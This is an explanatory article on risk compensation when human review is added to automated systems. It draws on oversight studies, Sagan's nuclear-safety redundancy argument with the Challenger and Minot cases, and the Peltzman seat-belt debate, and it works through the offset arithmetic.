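# Risk compensation when human review is added to automated systems

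## What does it mean for a later check to cause less care?

Risk compensation is a change in behaviour that offsets some or all of the safety a protective measure would otherwise provide. The idea comes mostly from research on road safety, where people have argued for decades over whether drivers in safer cars drive less carefully. The same question arises when an organisation that distrusts an automated system adds a person to check its work. The new checker will find some errors, but the people who handle the work earlier may take less care because they know someone will look at it again.

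A welfare office might use software to draft a decision on each claim. A caseworker reads the draft, then approves or corrects it. After a run of wrong decisions, the office adds a supervisor, who reads and signs every approved decision before the letter goes out. The caseworker is an upstream worker, meaning anyone whose work someone else later checks. The developers who built the software and the staff who run it are also upstream workers. The supervisor's reading is a downstream check, a later inspection or approval meant to catch upstream workers' errors. Its catch rate is the share of errors reaching the supervisor that the supervisor finds. An error that passes every check and reaches a claimant is an escaped error.

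Upstream relaxation is a fall in an upstream worker's care caused by knowing about the downstream check. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Don Norman (2004) summarises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan about nuclear security and describes the attitude as "the backup will catch any problem". A caseworker who grows careless because the caseload has doubled has not relaxed in this sense, even if the supervisor arrived in the same month. Care is also different from accuracy. A caseworker might spend less time on each file without making more mistakes, if the time saved had previously been spent on re-reading that seldom found errors.

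Some laws require chains like this one. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires one for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. The article has no similar clause about relying too much on the other verifier.

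One form of separate verification is a blinded check, in which the second person does not see the first person's verdict and so cannot be swayed by it. Blinding does little to stop the first person from taking less care, because they still know that someone else will look.

### Automation bias, social loafing and moral hazard

Several better-known effects resemble upstream relaxation from the outside, and it is easy to cite a study of one as evidence for another.

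Automation bias involves trust in an earlier step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The caseworker shows automation bias by accepting a wrong draft because the software produced it, and upstream relaxation by skimming the draft because the supervisor will read it. A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, illustrates the bias. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice, an adjusted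 difference of 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may be due to the loss of good advice on three cases.

No one's work in the trial went to a later checker, so the result is not evidence for or against upstream relaxation. A test of that would keep the software's drafts the same and vary whether caseworkers expect a supervisor to check their work. Both effects can also occur in one person at once, since a caseworker who relaxes may well do so by relying more on the software.

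Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some monitored it alone and others with a partner. Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even combined, the two partners' results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

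These partners shared one task at one stage, whereas a caseworker has a separate task and finishes it before the supervisor starts. A chain with separate stages often leaves a record of who made each error, which is closer to the condition in which the loafing disappeared. This difference could matter a good deal, but it could matter less if nobody shows caseworkers the record.

In moral hazard, people take more risk because someone else bears the cost. The standard example is the insured driver. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, defines it as the effect of insurance on how far people protect themselves when the insurer cannot observe what they do. Mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis is an example with several stages. A lender screened a borrower, made the loan and then sold it to investors, who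 bore the loss if the borrower defaulted. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, concluded that this practice weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain that the finding rests on a rule of thumb among mortgage buyers, who were much more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620. Lenders could therefore expect to sell a loan just above that score more easily than one just below it, although the borrowers were nearly alike. Comparing loans on either side of 620 isolates the effect of selling only if nothing else about lending changes at that score.

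A supervisor's check makes an escaped error less likely but may not shift any blame, whereas selling a loan shifts the loss without making default less likely. A caseworker who is held fully responsible for every wrong letter could still relax because fewer wrong letters will go out. In practice, a check often shifts blame as well. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) notes in *Independent Double Checks* that many practitioners see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of a double check. For those practitioners, moral hazard can add to any relaxation caused by the check itself.

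### The break-even arithmetic

Suppose the caseworker gets 2% of decisions wrong. Before the office added the supervisor, all of these errors reached claimants. The supervisor catches 80% of them, so 0.4% of decisions now reach claimants with an error, and the expected gain is 1.6 percentage points.

If the caseworker instead relaxes and gets 4% of decisions wrong, and the supervisor still catches 80% of those errors, then 0.8% of decisions are still wrong after review and the actual gain is 1.2 percentage points. The offset is the share of a measure's expected safety gain that is lost to changed behaviour, here 0.4 out of 1.6, or 25%. The caseworker makes twice as many errors as before, but claimants still receive fewer than half as many wrong decisions as they did without the supervisor.

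In general, let *e* be the upstream error rate without the check, *e′* the rate once the worker knows of it, and *c* the catch rate. Then:

escaped errors = *e′* × (1 − *c*)

offset = (*e′* − *e*) × (1 − *c*) / (*e* × *c*)

The gain from review disappears when the caseworker's error rate rises from *e* to *e′* = *e* / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the catch rate. With a catch rate of 80%, this is a fivefold rise, from 2% to 10%. If the error rate rises further, the offset exceeds 100% and the system is less safe than it was before the office added the review, which is called a backfire.

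Traffic research has an equivalent formula. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Leonard Evans (1991) wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. In the welfare office *f* is −0.25, and 0.75 times 1.6 gives the same 1.2 points. A value of −1 means no gain remains, and anything below −1 is a backfire. Evans also allowed for positive values, where people become more careful and the measure does better than expected. Partly for that reason, he thought the term "risk compensation" too narrow for the range of reactions on record. He also objected that it implies we know why people react as they do, and preferred "human behavior feedback".

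How large a drop in care a check can make up for depends heavily on its catch rate, which varies widely across hospital studies. In studies collected by ISMP, a second check found 95% of dispensing errors in one and 58% of drug errors during anaesthesia in another. In a simulation, nurses doing the second check with a checklist found 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. The table applies these catch rates to the welfare office's invented 2%.

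| Catch rate | Escaped errors if the worker does not relax | Upstream error rate at which the gain is gone | Offset if upstream errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 567% |
| 58% | 0.84% | 4.8% | 72% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 10% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 40% | 5% |

The weakest check leaves the organisation worse off than having no check if upstream workers' errors rise by more than about 18%. With the strongest check, their errors would have to rise twentyfold. A weak check is therefore more dangerous to rely on, but upstream workers may be unable to tell whether a check is weak or strong, because they see a second signature either way.

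An ISMP article calculates that a check with a 95% catch rate cuts an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This assumes that the first person still makes errors 10% of the time when a check is added. But the same article lists staff who "believe someone else will catch any mistakes" as one reason double checks fail. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP acknowledges that a 2019 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking is associated with fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking. ISMP still recommends double checks for selected high-risk tasks.

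### When the catch rate moves

All of these figures assume that the catch rate doesn't change as errors become more common, but it may. If the caseworker's errors double to 4% and seeing more of them makes the supervisor alert enough to catch 90%, then 0.4% escape and the offset is zero. If errors double but the supervisor's catch rate falls to 50%, then 2% escape and the whole gain is lost.

The effect of relaxing depends partly on the kind of error it adds. ISMP distinguishes errors that come from one person, such as a slip in calculating a dose, from errors that come from the person's surroundings, such as confusing two drugs because their labels are badly designed. A second person will seldom repeat the slip and will probably notice it, but may well be misled by the same labels. So a caseworker who becomes careless with arithmetic does limited damage, while one who stops questioning a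 misleading form may pass on errors that the supervisor is also likely to miss.

The effort of correcting an error matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed carbon dioxide emissions values that they believed an AI had read from tables in company reports. People who had to correct each value they flagged as wrong accepted more of the wrong values. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. A supervisor who must justify every rejected decision in writing faces similar extra work, and more of it when the caseworker takes less care. Beck and colleagues also measured overcorrection, in which reviewers change a correct suggestion. The simple sum omits overcorrection and counts trivial and grave errors equally.

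### Why relaxation does not prove harm

A study may find that caseworkers make more errors once they know about the supervisor, or that supervisors who trust the caseworkers read less closely. Neither finding establishes whether the office is less safe with the supervisor than without. Only a count of the wrong letters that reach claimants can settle that. In the worked example, the caseworker becomes much less careful, but the supervisor still prevents most of the harm.

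As Vrolix explains, economists who study drivers hypothesize that people give up some of the safety a measure adds in exchange for something else they want, such as speed. This hypothesis, called risk compensation, does not imply that people end up at more risk than before the measure.

Evans and Robert Herman measured this in a 1976 experiment. Drivers waited at a junction on private roads and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters set the waiting car to accelerate either normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration would have added half a second to the drivers' safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. This offset 74% of the added margin, leaving them 0.13 seconds more than they had with sluggish acceleration.

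Safety measures sometimes seem to backfire. Evans cites a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, in which drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, relative to the number of people using them. He suspected that the paint gave pedestrians an unjustified sense of security. The casualty counts cannot confirm that explanation, but they measure harm, which a study of how carefully people looked before crossing would not.

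An offset well below 100% can still be a reason to reconsider a check. At an offset of 25%, the welfare office pays a supervisor's full salary for three quarters of the protection it planned for. The supervisor may not be worth that salary, even if adding one doesn't make things worse.

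## What did Sagan argue about nuclear weapons safety?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined near misses with American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen. On this view, a backup can make a system less safe because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

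One of Sagan's cases concerns the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling above it so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, it could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed the base or only its communications had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have made the mistake the bomber was meant to prevent and concluded that it was under nuclear attack. Geoff Forden retells the story in Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post that borrows a title of Sagan's.

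In the book's conclusion, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety"; he did not blame incompetence. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate about the spread of nuclear weapons, he favoured sharing technology with new nuclear states if it made their weapons safer without making them readier to use. But he warned that a broad policy of making those weapons safer could be counterproductive because of what it might lead those states to believe.

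After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US nuclear sites rushed to add guards, and experts urged Congress to pay for more. Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* in response.

### Three ways added protection can fail

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) described three ways that adding guards, or any other safeguard, could make a system less secure.

In a common-mode error, a single fault disables every safeguard at once. Sagan illustrates this with an airliner in an extract from Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine can keep the aircraft flying if the first stops, but it can also explode and destroy the first. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails with a small probability *p*, the chance of losing the aircraft is about *p* with one engine, 0.8*p*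 with two and 1.2*p* with three. Two engines are therefore safer than one, but three are more dangerous than one. The equivalent danger among guards is an insider who works for the attackers.

Sagan called social loafing "social shirking". He thought engineers overlooked it because they borrowed the mathematics of redundancy from machines. A spare pump doesn't work differently because there is another pump, but organisations use "backup systems that are aware of one another". Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but this is only a guess, since nobody knows how a smaller group would have done.

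The remaining danger is overcompensation, in which people take on riskier operations because added protection makes a system seem safer. Unlike shirking, which makes guards less watchful, overcompensation can happen while every guard stays fully alert, because the organisation asks them to guard against more danger.

### The overcompensation argument, premise by premise

Sagan assumes that organisations want output as well as safety. A power company wants to sell electricity and NASA wants to launch shuttles, and both hold back partly because doing more would be dangerous. He also assumes that a new safeguard makes the danger look smaller, so managers use some of the added protection to do more or to work in worse conditions. His examples are driving faster, flying higher and producing more nuclear energy. He concludes that the expected gain in reliability "could be reduced or even eliminated".

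That conclusion allows for added risk to offset up to 100% of the safety gain. For the system to become less safe than before, managers usually have to overrate the safeguard as well. A manager who judges it correctly may trade some of the gain for output, but has less reason to give up more safety than the safeguard added. Sagan adds this premise when he discusses the space shuttle, saying that officials "falsely believed" their backup allowed them to operate in more dangerous conditions at no extra risk.

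In the welfare office, this would mean the director, rather than the caseworker, changes behaviour. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors reduces the share of decisions that reach claimants with a mistake from 2% to 0.4%. Suppose the director then feels safe enough to put five times as many claims through the software. The caseworker is as careful as ever and the error rate is still 0.4%, but as many wrong letters go out as before the supervisor was added. If the new claims are harder, more go out. A study that measured only the caseworker's care, or only the share of wrong decisions, would miss this.

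Sagan offers two main examples besides the speeding driver, who is familiar from the economist Sam Peltzman's theory of car safety. One is the child-resistant cap on aspirin bottles. According to Sagan, research demonstrates that laws requiring these caps led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. The laws would then have increased the harm they were meant to prevent. The claim needs evidence both that poisonings rose and that parents left the bottles out, since the first does not establish the second.

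He gives much more space to the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if hot gas burned past the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might slow the first seal. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported postponing, but according to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. One of the managers later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right, and said "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". But the cold had stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart.

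Other writers explain the decision to launch differently. The presidential commission on the accident stressed the pressure to launch on schedule. Sagan replies that the managers knew about the cold and discussed it that night under NASA's own safety rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that well-meaning people had followed procedures under which a risk counted as acceptable unless someone could prove otherwise. Sagan argues that these people trusted the backup, and that this is why nobody demanded more data or a few hours' delay.

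The testimony about the second O-ring makes this Sagan's best example, because people seldom say so plainly that a backup settled their doubts. But the testimony comes from managers explaining a fatal decision from memory, and nobody can know whether they would have launched with only one seal. Pressure to launch is also less of a rival explanation than Sagan suggests, because his own argument starts from a desire for output. The managers' trust in the backup was fatal only because the cold affected both rings, a common-mode error. If it had affected only one, the other might well have sealed the joint.

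### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads between two US Air Force bases, Minot in North Dakota and Barksdale in Louisiana, without anyone on board knowing about them. Sagan cited the flight as a recent case of the redundancy problem in *On the Brink*, his 2013 American Scholar review of a book on nuclear accidents. Nobody double-checked the missiles, he wrote, because "everyone assumed someone else would do it".

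The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles to Barksdale on pylons, which are frames that hold six missiles each. A bomber carries one pylon under each wing. Before each trip, staff at Minot were supposed to replace the warheads with inert payloads. Major General Douglas Raaberg interviewed more than seventy witnesses for *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* and traced the mistake to a schedule change about two weeks before the flight.

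The original plan was to send two pylons, G2203 and G2377. In mid-August a supervisor apparently replaced G2203 with another pylon, G2358, and staff prepared that one instead. The change appeared in a detailed list of jobs but not in the slides that supervisors used to run their meetings. A week later G2203 still had its warheads, but the slides continued to list it for the flight. An officer signed the slides, and the error passed into the official schedule for the whole base.

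On the morning of August 29, a handling team fetched G2377, which carried two paper signs marking it as ready for the ferry flight. The team then opened a second shelter and towed out G2203, which had no signs. Every missile has a small window, and staff can shine a flashlight through it to read a label and tell a warhead from an inert payload. The shelter held five pylons, and Raaberg concluded that the team did not have time to check them all.

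During the move, the head of the maintenance bay told a supervisor by telephone that G2203 had never been through her shop. The supervisor didn't find G2203 on the schedule he checked, so he called the team at the shelter, where someone told him he had the wrong schedule. Another schedule and a whiteboard listed G2203, so he let the move continue and never called her back. He took the whiteboard as separate confirmation, but its notes came from the same meeting slides that had missed the change. It repeated the original mistake, which is a common-mode error in Sagan's sense.

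In *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007), Jeffrey Lewis published the Air Force's own list of five procedural errors. Raaberg's interviews give some idea of why people made them.

| Error on the Air Force's list | What the investigation adds |
|---|---|
| Staff in the storage area did not examine all five pylons | Witnesses disagreed about who had the job |
| The driver began loading before the inspection was complete | The whole team seems to have entered the shelter at once |
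| The driver did not inspect the missiles before hooking up the trailer | The driver of the other pylon also skipped this check, because he was sure his load was inert |
| The control centre did not look up the pylon in its database | The controller said nobody had trained him to, and his supervisor agreed |
| The B-52's navigator did not check all the missiles | The navigator looked at one missile, on the inert pylon, and described being trained to make spot checks |

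The crew that attached the pylons to the aircraft had no instructions to check for warheads, so the navigator's inspection was the last chance to find them before take-off. The Arms Control Association's *Nuke Overflight Probes Continue* reports that four colonels lost their commands and that the general who announced the findings declined to explain why staff had not followed the procedures.

#### Overcompensation, shirking or indiscipline?

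Raaberg's account of the weeks before the flight gives some support to Sagan's reading. Members of the squadron that handled the weapons came to scheduling meetings with blank notebooks and relied on one another's word. Raaberg wrote that they "all assumed the other was doing their job" and summed up the failure as too much trust and no verification.

Most of this trust, however, was in people who had acted earlier. The driver assumed that someone had already prepared his load. Aircrew at Barksdale thought they were "only ferrying 'carcasses'" because Minot was supposed to have removed the warheads. Raaberg doesn't report anyone skipping a check because they expected a later person to catch the mistake. The incident is therefore evidence that later checkers relax, but not direct evidence that people relax when they expect a later check.

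The evidence for overcompensation is weaker. Someone would have to have chosen to do something more dangerous because there were many layers of checking. Barksdale sent the minimum crew, and its instructor pilot lacked the nuclear qualification the mission required. This made the flight riskier, but the reason seems to have been that everyone thought the missiles were harmless. The Air Force had also chosen to fly the missiles rather than move them by road. Flying would take eight months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million. Raaberg doesn't suggest that confidence in the checks influenced that choice.

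Raaberg blamed "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership", and this explanation has the most evidence behind it. Controllers had not learned to use the database. Some witnesses described spot checks as a habit in the bomber squadron, and training at Barksdale had shifted heavily towards conventional weapons. A sergeant on the handling team had failed a surprise test of the same missile check two months earlier. The explanations can overlap, because crews may have started making spot checks partly because the people before them had never sent a live warhead by mistake. An investigator would need to know whether crews checked more carefully when there were fewer people before them, and one incident isn't enough to show that.

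### How strong are the effects?

*Risk Analysis*, the journal that published Sagan's article, also published replies, the most detailed of which was *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by Matthew Bunn (2004), a nuclear security specialist at Harvard. Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance, and he added other reasons why a larger force might do worse, such as fatigue from overtime and weaker background checks when hiring is hurried. But no public data showed how strong any of these effects were, so Sagan's argument could not establish that any site should stop adding guards.

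Bunn made the point with Sagan's own illustration of shirking. One guard working alone is 75% effective. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, so two guards are 60% effective each, three are 45% effective, and six are worth nothing. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, then:

force effectiveness = 1 − (1 − *individual effectiveness*)^*number of guards*

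Bunn kept this structure but assumed that each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, rather than by 15 percentage points. He also tried a 5% reduction.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
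| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

The guards' effectiveness falls to zero at six only because the calculation uses subtraction. Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think each guard has become worthless. This is better evidence of what those people believe than of how well their guards perform, but it is hard to see why adding a sixth guard would make the other five worthless.

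The second row matters most for an organisation adding a single check. Without any shirking, two guards would be 94% effective, a gain of 19 points over one. Under Sagan's assumption, shirking offsets 52% of that gain, leaving 9 points. With Bunn's multipliers, it offsets 37% or 11%. Even on the most pessimistic of these curves, a second guard is worth having, and adding guards backfires only at the fifth.

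Bunn also described ways that adding guards could make each guard more effective. Guards at some US power plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force could also post two people wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. If one of five guards sides with three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty should make little difference.

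Bunn proposed using security exercises to replace the assumed curves with evidence. US nuclear sites already stage mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment resembling laser-tag guns, and researchers could compare results across guard forces of different sizes. He wanted independent teams to design the tests because guard forces would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. Bunn recognised that guards know when an exercise is taking place, so someone who dozes through an ordinary night shift may be alert for the test. Exercises would also provide little evidence about overcompensation, which depends on what managers decide to do between tests.

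Other replies questioned whether redundancy was the right way to frame the problem. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, argued that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe, and distinguished the logic of designing a system from that of running it. George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. His objection applies to the table, which assumes that one successful guard is enough. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

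Norman thought Sagan's list was too short. He added the "dedicated worker" problem, in which conscientious staff bypass a safeguard because it stops them from doing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. Such a worker may look as careless as one who trusts a backup, but the remedy is different, because telling staff that nobody will check after them would not stop them from propping the door open.

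### Simulating a growing guard force

In *How a System Backfires* (2007), Navid Ghaffarzadegan tried to test Sagan's three mechanisms with a computer simulation. He used system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities such as the number of guards affect one another over time. He published a journal version the following year.

In the simulation, security is the strength of the guard force divided by the strength needed. It starts at 80% of the desired level, with eight guards where ten are needed. Managers notice changes in security some months later and hire guards to close the gap they perceive. With no other effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's mechanisms, separately and in combination.

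When infiltrators among the guards introduced common-mode error, security rose and then fell as more guards were added. Social shirking alone made the guard force inefficient but did not cause added guards to reduce security, although it did make the infiltration problem worse. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many colleagues there are. He reported that other curves gave the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness levelled off above zero, a condition that rules out the collapse in Sagan's illustration.

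He modeled overcompensation by letting managers open new risky facilities when security seemed good. The number of facilities grows by 15% a year when security is exactly at the desired level and by 40% when it is 10% above that level, and growth stops when security is 15% below it. Managers also run existing facilities less intensively when they perceive a shortfall in security. As a result, guards and facilities increased together while security stayed around an acceptable level. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. In the shorter runs, it reduced the damage from infiltrators because managers cut back once they noticed problems.

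Overcompensation did more harm over a longer period. Ghaffarzadegan simulated six years with terrorists of different initial strengths, and security eventually fell in every case. Weaker terrorists only delayed the decline, because managers kept adding facilities until even a weak enemy could threaten them. The abstract of Ghaffarzadegan (2008) reports support for only two of Sagan's three hypotheses, although the long runs suggest that overcompensation can use up the margin that protects a system from other failures.

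Ghaffarzadegan chose the curves behind these results without data on real guards or managers. The simulation shows that, given those curves, Sagan's mechanisms need not each cause a backfire, and that they may do more harm together than apart. It doesn't test whether managers of real facilities expand at 15% a year, or at all, when they feel secure.

Two of the modeling choices also make it hard for overcompensation to backfire in the simulation. First, managers learn the true level of security within months and cut back when it drops. The *Challenger* managers had no such warning, because they had never seen cold disable both O-rings. Real nuclear sites are seldom attacked, so their managers could overrate their protection for years without finding out. Second, the simulation measures security as a ratio of guards to need, so doubling both the facilities and the guards leaves it unchanged.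 But if each facility still has the same small chance of a disaster, the country should expect about twice as many disasters.

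## Did safer cars lead people to drive more dangerously?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineers' studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these features. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving less carefully.

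### Speed as something drivers buy

In Peltzman's model, drivers accept a higher risk of death or injury in exchange for speed, thrills and an early arrival, which he called "driving intensity". A seat belt makes a crash less harmful, so going faster adds less expected injury. The model therefore predicts that belted drivers will go faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. The economist David Henderson, who heard Peltzman first present the results, gives an example in a post for Econlib. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his daughter asked to unbuckle her belt to fetch a book. He agreed, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

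Suppose a device halves the injury a driver can expect from a crash but does nothing to prevent crashes. The table gives invented figures for a year of driving. Each driver picks the driving style that maximizes the value of time saved minus expected injury.

| Driving style | Expected injury without device | Expected injury with device | Time saved, driver A | Time saved, driver B | Time saved, driver C |
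|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $100 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Brisk | $140 | $70 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Fast | $180 | $90 | $35 | $50 | $50 |
| Very fast | $240 | $120 | $40 | $60 | $90 |

Without the device, all three drive steadily. Driving briskly would save $25 worth of time but add $40 of expected injury, and the faster styles would bring an even larger net loss. With the device, driver A switches to brisk, B to fast and C to very fast. If nobody changed driving style, each driver's expected injury cost would fall from $100 to $50. Instead, A's falls to $70, an offset of 40%, B's falls to $90, an offset of 80%, and C's rises to $120, which is a backfire. All three are better off by their own reckoning, because they value the time saved more than the safety they gave up.

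The drivers differ only in how much they value going faster, which the theory cannot determine. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) make the same point in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, with a diagram in which a driver may use the whole benefit to be safer, use it all to go faster, or even end up less safe than before.

A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, works through a model in which the offset is exactly 100%. Its driver faces the constraint *intensity* = *S* × *risk*, where *S* stands for the car's safety technology, and maximises (1 − *risk*)^*c* × *intensity*^*d*, where *c* and *d* describe the driver's tastes. Solving this gives:

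*risk* = *d* / (*c* + *d*)

Safety technology no longer appears in the result, so a safer car leaves risk unchanged whatever the values of *c* and *d*. The complete offset therefore comes from the choice of formula, and a different one would give a different answer. According to the chapter, only data can establish the size of the offset.

The theory makes one testable prediction, that safer cars should lead to more deaths among people outside them. Belts and padding protect only the people inside the car. If driver A crashes 40% more often, pedestrians face more danger and get none of the protection.

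### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman used the statistical relationship between road deaths and economic and other conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations, then compared this estimate with the actual rate. In the article's abstract, quoted by LibreTexts, he called the offsets "virtually complete". Figures over time implied that the rules had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Comparisons between places did not show this pattern. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a short book from the same year, Peltzman (1975) more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

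Peltzman's finding depended on equations that predicted the death rate without the regulations, which nobody could observe. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, from 1976, reconstructed the equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some variables were arbitrary choices, some were correlated with one another, and important factors were missing. Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers also disagreed with records of their accident rates.

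Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the death rates Peltzman used. Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians and cyclists as people outside cars, and had used indirect measures of driving behaviour. When Robertson accounted for how far cars and motorcycles were involved and removed the distorting measures, the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no sign that people drove regulated cars more dangerously, and no effect on pedestrian deaths.

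Peltzman published a reply alongside the 1976 critique. Much later, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also said that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response, which is true of some of them. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour in figures over time, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. But Robertson rejected both the theory of driver behaviour and the estimate. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

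Similar analyses produced offsets of nearly 100%, a smaller amount and about zero, which is a good reason to doubt that overall death rates could settle the question. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993) used individual accident reports instead and found support for offsetting. Both inattentive and aggressive driving seemed to increase as conditions became safer. This matters for a theory about speed because drivers may also respond to protection by paying less attention.

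### Seat-belt laws and airbags

Seat-belt laws provide a better test because US states adopted them at different times. New York passed the first in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, combined records of deaths and belt use from across the country from 1983 to 1997. They examined deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

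People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws could explain. They found that belt use reduced deaths in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. When they left out this correction, they could reproduce some earlier findings that seemed to show compensation.

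In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) replicated these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced the death rate in cars by 5 to 9%. Most of the analyses showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But in three of the four analyses that gave populous states more weight, those deaths rose after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement.

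A small offset is therefore still possible, but it would be unlikely to cancel the gain. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them. A 5% fall in deaths in cars would save 1,750 lives, while a 5% rise in deaths outside them would add 250 deaths, about a seventh as many. The 1,750 is a net figure, so it would already include any extra deaths in cars caused by belted drivers driving carelessly.

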